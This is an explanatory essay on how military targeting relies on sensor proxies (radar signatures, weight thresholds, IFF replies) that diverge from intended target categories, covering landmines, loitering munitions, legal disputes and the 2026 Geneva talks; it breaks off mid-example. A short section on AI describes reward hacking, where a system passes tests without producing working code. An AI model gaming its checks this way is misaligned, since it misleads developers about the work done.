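# Specifying target classes through sensor proxies and the gap from intended categories

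## From an intended target to a sensor test

Military orders usually name a kind of target, such as hostile aircraft, enemy armour or combatants. The crews and weapons that carry out these orders rely on measurements, such as a radar return or the heat of an engine, and things the commander did not intend to strike can produce the same measurements. On 2 March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, described the loss as an apparent friendly-fire incident, with the cause still under investigation.

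The intended category is the class of things the person giving the order means to strike, in this case presumably Iranian attackers. A proxy is a measurable feature that a crew or a machine uses to test whether something belongs to that category. Something outside the category that passes the test is a false positive, and a member of the category that fails it is a false negative. The F-15Es were false positives of the kind soldiers call fratricide or friendly fire. The Pentagon dropped the term "friendly fire" in December 2026, after one American aircraft brought down an American F-16, and its spokesman said the department would use "incorrect targeting" instead (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

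### The chain from intent to firing

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO's targeting doctrine progressively narrows the choice of targets through a series of decisions. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, decides which sets of targets commanders may consider. The commander then issues guidance, and intelligence staff look for objects that fit it, describe them and add them to a list of candidates. Reviewers check how accurate and current the intelligence is, whether each object is a lawful military objective, and whether an attack on it would comply with the rules of engagement, a command's orders on when, where and against what its forces may fire. The commander approves a ranked list of the objects that pass. The crew may not fire until it has positive identification, a required level of certainty (often "reasonable certainty")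 that the object in front of it is the lawful target on the list.

Targets that appear too late for this process go through a shortened version, and in close combat the people at the weapon make the whole choice. Crews may also fire in self-defence, which U.S. Air Force doctrine treats as a right inherent in all rules of engagement. The doctrine normally leaves the details, such as whether a crew may also defend others, to written special instructions. A crew firing in self-defence judges whether the object is attacking or about to attack, and may never determine what the object is.

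In an invented example, a commander wants to stop rocket fire on a town, and the intended category is enemy mobile rocket launchers. The rules of engagement confine attacks to one valley and require reasonable certainty. Someone then has to write criteria that a sensor operator or programmer can use: a heavy vehicle of a certain length with a raised frame on its back. An infrared camera measures the outline of each passing vehicle, and software scores its resemblance to that description from 0 to 100. The weapon fires when the score reaches a set threshold. The test does not check whose launcher it is, because an outline does not show ownership, or whether the launcher still works. Sari uses a similar example to make the legal point that establishing that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives does not settle whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry.

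When a machine carries out the last steps alone, the written criteria become a target profile, the set of sensor conditions under which the weapon applies force. Article 36, a British group that works for public scrutiny of weapons, calls a target profile "only an approximation of intent". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists what the sensors of such weapons measure: heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. The list does not include enemy or civilian status.

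The Israeli Harpy is an armed drone that waits over an area for a target. As Sari describes it, the drone searches a predefined area for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a library of known hostile signatures, and commits to attack any match without further human confirmation. A match therefore also serves as validation and approval, replacing checks that several people would otherwise make at different stages.

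According to the ICRC, the performance of such a weapon depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately the sensor detects what the profile requires, how reliable the software or fuse is, and how accurate the strike is. Engineers can perfect the sensor, fuse and aim and still have a weapon that hits the wrong things, because those improvements don't change the profile.

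The ICRC and Sari disagree about who has to make up the difference, and when. The ICRC wants commanders to judge, at activation, every strike the weapon might make over its whole area and running time, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. It considers this possible only under strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings. Sari argues that nobody can complete the check at activation, because the legal duty to verify a target attaches to the particular object, which is still unknown at that point. If Sari is right, some of the verification has to happen after launch, when a machine applying the profile may be the only thing left to carry it out.

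### Moving the threshold

Suppose 1,000 vehicles cross the valley in a week and 50 of them are enemy launchers. The base rate, the share of observed objects that belong to the intended category, is then 5 per cent. The table gives invented but plausible counts for three threshold settings.

| Weapon fires at a score of | Launchers hit | Launchers missed (false negatives) | Other vehicles hit (false positives) | Other vehicles left alone |
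|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 48 | 2 | 190 | 760 |
| 60 or more | 40 | 10 | 57 | 893 |
| 80 or more | 25 | 25 | 10 | 940 |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 80 spares 180 vehicles that the commander never meant to strike, but the weapon also fails to identify 23 more launchers. With the same camera and software, changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors. Reducing both requires a better measurement, or a second one that fails on different vehicles from the first.

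The right row in the table depends on how much harm each kind of error would do in a given situation, which the table doesn't show. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile has reason to accept a low threshold, because a single false negative could sink the ship. On a road full of refugees, there is reason to set a high one, because a false positive could kill civilians. The law also favours caution. The ICRC notes that under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is presumed to be civilian in cases of doubt. Whoever sets the threshold at 60 is therefore judging whose lives to put at risk, even if the number reaches the weapon as a technical setting.

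The base rate matters as much as the threshold, but it is easier to overlook because it is a fact about the valley rather than the weapon. With the threshold at 60, the weapon in the table fires 97 times and hits a launcher 40 times, or about 41 per cent of the time. If most of the launchers leave, so that only 5 of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the same weapon with the same error rates hits 4 launchers and about 60 other vehicles, and only about 6 per cent of its shots are correct. A test report that gave the share of launchers detected (80 per cent) and the share of other vehicles wrongly hit (6 per cent) would give the same figures in both cases. The same arithmetic applies when the test is whether an aircraft answers a radio challenge.

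### Defining features and evidence

Some sensors measure a feature that defines the intended category. If the order is to attack any active radar, radar emission is such a feature, because a radar that stops emitting is no longer active. The sensor may still misread a signal, but nobody has to infer membership from some other feature. Most proxies, however, are only evidence of membership. They tend to accompany it, but they can also appear in things outside the category or be absent from things inside it.

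Which of the two applies to a measurement depends on how the commander has framed the category. Commanders who send a Harpy-like weapon over a border presumably care about air defences that could shoot down their aircraft. For that category, radar emission is evidence that a target belongs to it. A missile battery that keeps its radar off is a false negative, and a cheap transmitter that imitates a battery is a false positive. Rewording the order as "active radars" removes both errors from the weapon's test record, but the silent battery is still there, so the gap is now between the order and the reason for giving it.

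International law draws a related distinction between objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, and objects that become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC compares two weapons. One responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other looks for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and it carries a high risk of striking similar trucks in which civilians are fleeing. Such a truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and a sensor that measures shape cannot detect when that use begins or ends. Partly for these reasons, the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

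The legal distinction does not quite match the distinction between defining features and evidence. A submarine's signature is only evidence that the object is an enemy submarine, since an allied navy might operate the same type. It is strong evidence because few other things in the sea have a similar signature, and it stays strong from one hour to the next. The truck's outline is weak evidence, and its strength depends on who is on the road at the time.

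The Kuwaiti incident drew attention to another weak kind of evidence, a missing signal. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio challenge, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, it was unclear whether the American jets had theirs on. A former pilot told the magazine that even silent transponders would be "not a basis to engage those aircraft" unless the aircraft also showed hostile intent. Enemy aircraft and friendly aircraft with their transponders off both fail to give a friendly reply, so the lack of one cannot define either group.

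The evidence is even weaker when the targets are people. Sensors would have to rely on contours, features, gestures and similar signs, which Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) calls "proxy indicators", and a person's contour does not make them a combatant. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. The two movements can look alike to a sensor, although the law forbids attacking the first soldier and permits attacking the second.

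### Five sources of the gap

A proxy can fail to match the intended category for different reasons, which require different fixes. The grouping below is provisional and not taken from any manual or treaty, and a single incident can fall under more than one heading.

- Mismatch built in at design: the chosen feature never separated the intended category from everything else, so the test picks out the wrong things even when every part works.
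- Changed setting: the feature separated the two well enough where the designers tried it, and no longer does so in the place or at the time of use.
- Broken or missing signal: the equipment that should reveal what an object is fails, stays off or transmits the wrong thing.
- Drift in practice: the people who apply the test move away from the written procedure little by little, until the test they actually apply is a different one.
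- Exploitation: an adversary, or the very system that someone is optimising, produces the measured feature without the thing it stands for, or hides the feature while the thing remains.

A more reliable transponder helps when a signal is broken, but not when the sensor test was mismatched to the intended target at the design stage. Retraining a crew may correct drift, but it will not stop an enemy who has learned which signal to imitate. War aggravates several of these problems at once. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (the transmission of false signals), deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the dangers, and notes that they are less present in peacetime settings. A weapon may therefore perform better on the test range than in war.

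### Why the question arises for AI systems

Developers of AI systems also have to state what they want through something they can measure. A company that wants a program to write working software may train it to raise the share of automatic tests that its code passes. The tests are a proxy for working software, and code can pass them without working. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way that does not serve what the score was meant to measure. Training keeps changing the system in whatever direction raises the score, whereas a landmine's pressure plate stays the same however many lorries drive past. Any shortcut to passing the tests that is found during training therefore becomes more likely to recur.

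Developers specify other goals through examples. They collect pictures labelled "tank" and pictures without that label, and training finds features that distinguish the two sets. Nobody writes the criteria down, and the features may have little to do with what a person would call a tank. In a November 2019 policy note, Article 36 argued that a commander could know what a weapon's machine-learned profile is for without knowing which physical characteristics will trigger it, and so could not judge which civilian objects might also match. The group proposed banning weapons with such profiles. In the rocket-launcher example, by contrast, a careful officer could read the criteria and object that some lorries also have a raised frame.

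## Mines and munitions that find their own targets

Any officer can read the targeting criteria of a pressure-activated landmine, because they amount to a single number. Richard Moyes made the landmine his main example in *Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper for Article 36. He begins with two ways of directing a weapon. A person who fires a rifle or drops an ordinary bomb chooses a place and time, believing the target is there, and the weapon needs no description of what it will hit. Someone laying a mine instead chooses a kind of target, without knowing when one will come along. When something does, the mine relies on a sensor reading rather than a person looking at it.

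### What a pressure plate responds to

In a common type of anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a spring under a plate. Anything that presses on the plate with more than about 10 kg of weight compresses the spring and sets off the charge. An anti-vehicle mine can work the same way, with a threshold of about 150 kg and more explosive. Moyes gives these figures as illustrations, and real models vary. Some have a tripwire instead of a plate, so their threshold is a pulling force. Under the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, an anti-personnel mine is one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition doesn't specify how the mine detects a person, and many designers chose weight.

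Armies that lay such mines presumably want to stop enemy soldiers or vehicles, but many other things are heavy enough to set them off. Moyes mentions other people, animals and vehicles, and we can infer more specific examples from ordinary body weights.

| Threshold | Intended category | What else presses that hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | Enemy soldiers | Civilians, including most children over two; the minelayer's own troops; medics; wounded or surrendering soldiers; sheep, goats and large dogs; almost any vehicle |
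| 150 kg | Enemy vehicles | Cars, tractors, buses and ambulances; friendly military vehicles; loaded carts; cattle and horses; for an instant, some running adults |

Running adults appear in the table because a running foot can strike the ground with more than twice the runner's weight.

A stiffer spring prevents most pedestrians from triggering a mine, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a school bus, and no spring can distinguish a soldier from a farmer of the same build. In the rocket-launcher example, a higher threshold at least made each shot more likely to hit a launcher. Weight has almost nothing to do with which side someone is on, so the mismatch is part of the pressure plate's design and changing the setting won't fix it.

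A mine also keeps working for as long as its parts last. Suppose that 20 enemy soldiers and 5 farmers use a track during a month of fighting, and that only farmers use it for the next ten years. During the fighting, 80 per cent of the people who might step on the mine belong to the intended category. Afterwards none of them do, though the mine's spring still works as reliably as it did on the first day. Moyes argues more generally that an unintended result becomes more likely the longer a weapon operates and the more varied the things it encounters.

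Nobody can make the plate better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians, so the remedies have had to control who can reach it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons, requires armies to lay certain landmines only inside a marked perimeter, with military monitors and a fence or something similar to keep civilians out. In November 2006, 25 states reaffirmed that approach in a declaration on anti-vehicle mines. If civilians cannot reach the plate, whoever steps on it is more likely to be a soldier. But Moyes notes that fences fall down and monitors flee while the mines stay active. He also worries that the method shifts the burden onto civilians, who have to keep away. The states that joined the Mine Ban Treaty stopped trying to manage anti-personnel mines and banned them.

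### Anti-handling devices and sensitive fuzes

The ban covers anti-personnel mines but leaves anti-vehicle mines lawful. The two differ mainly in their trigger and the size of their charge. Two engineering developments made that difference hard to police.

An anti-handling device protects an anti-vehicle mine from clearance by setting it off when someone lifts or tampers with it. This gives a mine with a 150 kg plate a second target profile, which one person can match by hand. The treaty's drafters allowed such devices on anti-vehicle mines, which do not become anti-personnel mines under its definitions merely because they carry one. The treaty defines an anti-handling device as one that responds to tampering or other intentional disturbance, but a tilt switch detects only movement, whether intentional or not. An engineer who lifts the mine to disarm it and a child who tips it over out of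 curiosity may produce the same movement.

Sensitive fuzes cause a similar problem through the mine's main trigger. If an anti-vehicle mine is set off by a tripwire, or by a thin upright rod that fires the mine when tilted, a person walking through long grass may set it off. The mine is still officially an anti-vehicle mine, but people also fit its target profile. States argued about such fuzes in CCW discussions on mines other than anti-personnel mines.

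Moyes describes both arguments as concerns that the target profile of an anti-vehicle mine might be too similar to that of an anti-personnel mine. He concludes that governments have already treated target profiles as something they can regulate, and could do the same for newer weapons. The history also shows that a legal category based on the designer's purpose is hard to enforce, because two mines with the same trigger can be classified differently when their makers describe them differently. A rule about what sets a mine off would be easier to check, since an inspector can test the trigger.

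### Richer signatures

Naval influence mines and acoustic torpedoes measure more informative things than weight. An influence mine fires without contact, in response to a ship's magnetic field, its noise, the change in water pressure under its hull, or some combination of these. An acoustic torpedo steers towards the sound of a vessel. Moyes thinks that a weapon programmed with the sounds of individual enemy ships might respond to few other things, if any. Like landmines, these weapons still explode when sensor readings satisfy a rule, without anyone looking at the vessel. Minesweeping crews exploit this by towing equipment that imitates a ship's magnetic field and noise, so that mines go off with no ship above them. A very narrow profile can also cause a weapon to miss an intended target, because an enemy ship with a damaged propeller may sound different.

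Moyes imagines a land weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines, and a commander who wants to use it against armoured vehicles. If engineers tested it only on armoured vehicles, they could truthfully report that it finds them, but the commander still wouldn't know what it does on a road with lorries. Moyes therefore suggests requiring users to know what else fits the weapon's target profile. Where a profile covers both civilian and military objects, he suggests either forbidding the weapon in places where the two mix or requiring the user to keep civilians out.

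Some participants in the international talks proposed adding a second profile, for things the weapon must spare. The weapon would hold fire, for example, if it detected a medical emblem near the target. Moyes objects that this reverses the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, because an exclusion list protects only those that display a sign the sensor can read. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. Fighters who learned that a red cross stops the weapon would also have a reason to paint one on a truck. He is less troubled by a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because few protected things appear around a warship, and those that do appear in predictable ways.

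### Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari compares two Israeli munitions whose target profiles work differently by dividing the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks. The attacker must gather information about an object, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the same one. He calls the last task individuation.

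The Harpy attacks radars whose emissions match a stored library. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is, and it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. Sari argues that people complete the legal decision before launch, when they determine that enemy air-defence radars are military objectives, build the library and set the confidence required for a match. The weapon gathers some of the information, assesses the match and picks out the particular radar to attack. He considers this a modest delegation because the Harpy confirms its target "by the very feature that defines the category" and strikes at once, so it does not have to keep track of the right object over time.

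The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera. Its maker, Rafael, announced in 2019 that the bomb could use deep learning to learn the features of a target type before a strike and then look for them as it approached. In the standard use Rafael described, the pilot chooses the type and assigns each weapon a particular target. If a weapon cannot find its assigned target, whether it may attack another depends on the user's policy. Rafael said that automatic selection of a secondary target might be added later.

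Sari then supposes a more independent use, in which operators send a weapon of this kind to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns without knowing where any of them are. The weapon has to classify each object it detects, rank those that qualify, distribute its attack among them and follow a chosen one until impact. People still define the target categories in advance, but the weapon now classifies objects by learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely those features match the legal category. Sari adds that if the system also adjusted its own profiles or confidence levels, it would become hard to tell whether the system was applying the operator's legal decision or making a new one.

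### What a radar signature leaves open

The contrast between the two weapons is real, but it depends on the intended target category. A radar that emits a listed signal is by definition an "active radar of a listed type". But Sari's category is hostile air-defence radars, and he does not discuss who operates a radar that matches the library.

A radar signature consists of properties such as frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. These can identify a model of radar but not normally the army operating it, because armies sell, donate and capture radars. Russia and Ukraine have both operated Soviet-designed S-300 and Buk air-defence systems, so a library entry for one of their radars could match batteries on both sides of the front. A neutral neighbour might also own the same model. A library could in principle record the small irregularities that distinguish individual transmitters,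 but that would help only with transmitters already recorded and traced to an owner.

The label "hostile" therefore rests on someone's judgement that only the enemy will be transmitting with that equipment in this search area during these hours. That judgement may be excellent, for example over an island where the enemy has the only air defences. But it may become wrong within a day if the front moves or an ally brings up a battery of the same type, and the signature will look the same.

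Harpy still has an advantage over the camera-guided weapon because its proxy leaves less for people to establish beforehand. If the library is good and nobody is imitating the signal, a match shows that the object is an active air-defence radar. The commander must still establish whose radar it is, which knowledge of the area can often answer. After a learned visual match, the commander must establish both who owns the object and whether it is a self-propelled gun at all. Harpy's signal is not enough by itself, though Sari's description might suggest that it is.

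### Military by nature, purpose or use

Information gathered before launch stays accurate longer for some targets than for others. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

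Military radars, like tanks and warships, contribute to military action by their nature. A hotel contributes by its use while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may contribute by its purpose, meaning its intended future use, when enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC gives the hotel and the bridge as examples of objects whose status can change significantly and quickly.

A target profile fixed before launch contains nothing about what has happened since. This may not matter much for a warship, because if its shape and sound were good evidence at launch, they usually still will be hours later. But a hotel that troops have been using has the same walls, windows and heat the morning after they leave. A better camera would not solve this, because the departure that changed the hotel's legal status may have left no trace on the building. Purpose is even harder to specify, since the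 attacker has to work out what the enemy plans to do. The ICRC describes the clues to such plans as nuanced, dependent on context and impossible to list exhaustively, which makes them poorly suited to a standard profile.

Even objects that are military by nature can fail the second condition. A tank abandoned years ago still looks like a tank, but destroying it may bring no advantage. The ICRC therefore allows such objects to be classified in advance only "to some extent", and it wants the user to consider everything else that could trigger the weapon. The ICRC would call it an indiscriminate attack if a commander activated a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or without finding out what else could trigger it.

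### The dispute over when verification happens

The ICRC and Sari both accept that an autonomous weapon can choose and strike a target without anyone intervening after activation, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. The ICRC makes its argument in the March 2026 version of its paper.

1. The rules on attacks require judgement about particular circumstances, and people have to exercise it. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful.
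2. By definition, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation.
3. People must therefore make the legal judgements by the time they activate the weapon. Each strike counts as an attack that begins at that moment, much as the CCW's protocol on mines already applies several rules on attacks when someone lays a mine.
4. Because users cannot know what will trigger a strike, their judgement has to cover every possible strike.
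5. Nobody can do this unless the possible outcomes are few, so a treaty should limit the targets, area, duration and situations of use.

Sari starts from the wording of the verification duty and reaches a different end.

1. Under Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides on it must take every feasible step to verify "the objectives to be attacked". That means the particular object, not the category it belongs to.
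2. When a weapon chooses its own target, no particular object exists for the user to verify at activation.
3. The user therefore cannot complete the duty at activation, and it continues to apply afterwards.
4. If no person intervenes afterwards, either the machine performs part of the verification or every weapon of this kind is unlawful.
5. Neither the ICRC nor most states believe that every such weapon is unlawful. The law must therefore allow a machine to perform part of the verification.

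Sari has good support for his claim that the duty concerns the particular object. The ICRC's draft rules of 1958 required attackers to make sure that objectives were "duly identified". Norway's military manual tells planners to locate "the right person". In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeal judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a case-by-case assessment of whether attacks were lawful, and refused to settle the question from the general character of the zones where the attacks took place.

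His next step is more open to challenge. A defender of the ICRC can agree that the duty concerns the particular object and still hold that a user can fulfil it in advance. If a naval staff establishes that every vessel in a closed strait tonight will be an enemy warship, it has established that any vessel the weapon hits there tonight will be one, without knowing which vessel that will be. The less certain the staff is about what may enter, the smaller the area or the shorter the time has to be, and the ICRC proposes limits on both.

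Sari's best answer is that facts change after activation. If a hospital ship enters the strait at midnight, the judgement made earlier that evening is no longer true, and only something still collecting information can discover this. He reads the duty as continuing, and military manuals support him. Britain's requires staff to review target lists constantly as new information arrives. In *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the article published by the Lieber Institute, he uses the ICRC's own position to argue against it. The ICRC says that attackers must gather and analyse information up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it. If the attack begins at activation, everything that follows happens during the attack, and in a weapon that selects its own targets, the machine collects the information. Harpy's ability to break off when a radar goes silent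 is a small example. No judgement at launch could replace that check, and it would be odd for the law to give it no weight.

Sari's argument depends on people being excluded more completely than the answer excludes them. A weapon that can operate without intervention may still have someone watching it, and the ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all present systems in real time and can intervene. The treaty it proposes would require effective supervision, including the ability to intervene in time and deactivate the weapon. A supervisor with a video link could spot the hospital ship. Sari's argument applies fully to a munition that has flown out of radio contact, because a supervisor can no longer intervene.

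They also disagree about what a match means. Sari argues that a system does work that the verification duty requires when it senses an object and compares it with a profile to a required level of confidence, and that nobody can cleanly separate the technical part of this work from the legal part. The duty falls on people, but he finds nothing in its wording that prevents them from using machines to carry it out. He also thinks a weapon gives effect to the legal presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence is too low.

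The most serious difficulty for this view is that a match with a proxy shows that an object is a military objective only if the profile and the legal category coincide at that place and time, which the weapon usually cannot check. A recogniser that is 95 per cent confident it sees a utility truck may be right about the truck, but that figure does not measure whether soldiers or a fleeing family are inside, which is the doubt that matters in law. Sari partly allows for this by treating the choice of confidence level as a question about whether the system and its programming are adequate, and by acknowledging that a learned proxy may track the legal category poorly. People have to settle both matters before launch, which is close to what the ICRC asks of them.

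In practice the two positions are nearer than the argument over principle suggests. Attackers must also refrain from strikes that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the two before the weapon has found a specific target, because both depend on what the target is and what surrounds it. He sees three ways to comply:

- The weapon returns control to a person, which slows the attack.
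- The weapon makes the assessment itself, which he accepts is beyond current systems.
- The weapon breaks off whenever civilians or civilian objects would be at risk, which greatly reduces its usefulness.

A weapon that followed the last course would end up in the kind of places to which the ICRC wants to confine such weapons. Sari also holds that, other things being equal, people must take part when they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can. The remaining difference is that Sari would let the limits loosen as machines improve, whereas the ICRC would write them into a treaty.

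### The 2026 talks in Geneva

States have discussed these questions under the CCW since 2014, most recently in a Group of Governmental Experts that works by consensus. Its chair keeps a draft known as the rolling text. According to Sari, the version of 5 June 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. A system still qualifies if people determine a set of potential targets or their characteristics in advance, but not if those planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

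Harpy in its searching mode would presumably meet this definition, while a missile that a crew fires at one chosen radar would not. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari excludes them because they react passively and do not choose between alternatives, and the expert group has treated them as a matter for the CCW's existing protocol on mines. That may be a sensible way to divide up legal work, but landmines still have the proxy problem, because a spring sorts whatever steps on it, however crudely, into things that set off the mine and things that don't.

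The June text would prohibit some systems and require armies to use the rest in accordance with existing law. It calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, but not constant direct control. The weapon's critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and people remain responsible. One provision requires a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could require a human either to answer for the assessment or to carry it out. The ICRC would favour the stricter reading, that a human must carry it out. In his Lieber Institute post, published a week before the group's last session opened on 31 August, Sari urged the group to adopt the looser reading, arguing that the stricter one would make every weapon within the definition unlawful.

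An earlier draft had come close to naming the target profile as the central issue. In September 2025 delegates discussed defining identification as a system scanning its surroundings and matching a person or object against a pre-determined profile. The December draft kept the word "identify" but dropped the definition. Sari also finds nothing in the June text that indicates which parts of verification a machine may perform.

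The states most opposed to new binding rules argue that existing law is enough. The legal news service Jurist reported that at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

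There is a reasonable case for this. The ICRC itself says that existing rules apply to weapons of any technology and already prohibit those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Warships have carried the Phalanx, an automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles, since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Some delegations in the expert group feared that a broad definition would restrict weapons that armies already use lawfully, including homing missiles. Several also objected that the idea of human control appropriate to the context is vague and does not clearly reflect any existing rule. Too much regulation, as well as too little, may put civilian lives at risk. Britain told the group in March 2019 that new technology could offer smaller and more precise weapons for use in towns, a statement that Moyes quotes with some reserve.

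The claim that existing law is enough is harder to reconcile with the dispute over verification. The ICRC and Sari read the same treaty article but disagree about whether a commander can comply with it at the moment of launch. Armies that adopted different readings could use identical weapons under quite different restrictions, each believing it had followed the law. However, Sari warned in the Lieber Institute post that a shallow definition of human involvement would be worse than none, because it could push states' later rules in unhelpful directions.

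Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the November conference. It then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reported that the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that the 128 member states put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol.

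The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, while the ICRC regretted that it lacked a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, suggests how far the need for consensus held the majority back, although Jurist described the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument.

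## Identification friend or foe and the rules for firing on unknown aircraft

The Geneva talks concern weapons that select a target without an operator. Most decisions to fire on aircraft still involve a person, but since the invention of radar that person has often had to decide about an aircraft nobody can see. A radar return gives an aircraft's position and movement but not its owner. Air forces mainly use IFF to identify aircraft, and the rules of engagement have to specify what crews should do when an aircraft does not reply.

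### The question and the answer

After the 1991 Gulf War, a committee of the US Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, to study friendly fire. The chapter *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* in the office's report, *Who Goes There* (1993), describes how the Mark XII, then the standard American IFF system, exchanges a question and an answer.

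1. A radar detects an aircraft. A second antenna, mounted with the radar's and pointing the same way, sends a question along the same line at a frequency of 1.03 GHz.
2. The question is a pair of short pulses, and the gap between them determines its meaning. A gap of 3 microseconds is Mode 1, 5 microseconds is Mode 2 and 8 microseconds is Mode 3.
3. A transponder on the aircraft measures the gap and replies in all directions at 1.09 GHz. Two pulses 20.3 microseconds apart mark the start and end of the reply. Between them are twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² or 4,096 different replies.
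4. The interrogator matches the reply to the direction of the radar beam, and the result appears beside the aircraft's return on the operator's screen.

No antenna sends energy in only one direction, so an aircraft off to the side might also pick up the question. Some interrogators therefore send an extra pulse everywhere except where the radar is pointing. If a transponder receives the extra pulse more strongly than the question, it does not reply.

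This equipment detects a working transponder with the right settings. The reply is a proxy for "friend" only because friendly forces fit their aircraft with these transponders, keep them running and load the right codes.

### From brighter radar returns to Mode 5

In 1928 the British were considering sirens, whistles and "singing" wires to make their aircraft recognisable in cloud. Radar made identification urgent. In 1937 they ran a wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and used a switch to change its effective length, so that the radar return grew and shrank in a recognisable pattern. This worked for single aircraft, but the patterns from a group would have run together. Two years later the US Navy got a similar effect by putting rotating rods on a destroyer, but any enemy could easily have copied them.

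The first transponders, Marks I and II, picked up the radar's pulse and sent back a stronger one, which made the aircraft show up brightly on the screen. Mark I needed adjusting in flight, and in service the adjustment was right only about half the time. As radars multiplied, no transponder could cover all their frequencies. Mark III, the wartime standard for the American, British and Canadian air forces, therefore used a frequency band separate from the radar's.

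After the war, Mark X introduced the modes described above. Civil aviation adopted the Mark X format in the 1950s, and air traffic controllers still use Mode 3 under the name Mode A. An airliner can therefore reply to a Mode 3 interrogation, and so could an enemy aircraft with a civilian transponder.

Work on the encrypted Mode 4 began in 1954. It was meant to stop an enemy from asking the question, which would make friendly aircraft reveal themselves, or giving the answer, which would let the enemy fly past the defences. A Mode 4 question starts with four timing pulses, followed by up to 32 more that carry an encrypted message. The transponder replies only if the message is valid, sending three pulses after one of sixteen possible delays. The codes have to change regularly, because an enemy could record a valid question and transmit it again. In 1993 crews still set them mechanically from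 printed keys.

A planned successor, the Mark XV, would have changed codes automatically, perhaps every second, and spread its signal over a wider range of frequencies to resist jamming and interception. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1990. The forecast was for at least 17,000 sets, but the expected price would have left some aircraft and vehicles without one. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* calls this a distressing prospect, since a friend without a set cannot reply.

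Mode 5, which the military news site StrategyPage (2013) described as a recent upgrade to NATO's IFF standard, uses several of the same ideas, including stronger encryption and codes tied to the time of day. Better encryption makes a false reply harder to produce, but it does not help when the equipment fails, as happened with Mode 4 in 2003 and with an American warship's IFF in 2024.

### What silence is evidence of

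*Avoiding Fratricide*, the Office's chapter on general principles, treats a reply to a reliable system as positive evidence of a friend, but does not treat the lack of a reply as positive evidence of an enemy. Such systems sort aircraft into friends and unknowns.

Unknown aircraft include enemy aircraft but also every airliner, because airliners do not carry Mode 4. In 1993 they also included many allied aircraft, since few American allies used the Mark XII. A friendly aircraft can also be unknown because its transponder is broken, jammed, damaged in combat or loaded with the wrong code, as in northern Iraq in 1994, or because the pilot has switched it off. Several experienced pilots told the Office that in Vietnam they turned their sets off on entering enemy airspace, because they feared that an interrogation signal from either side would trigger a reply and reveal them.

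How much silence proves depends on how many friends and enemies are flying. Suppose there are 100 friendly aircraft for every enemy, that 2 per cent of friends fail to reply, and that no enemy manages to reply. For each enemy, two friends are silent:

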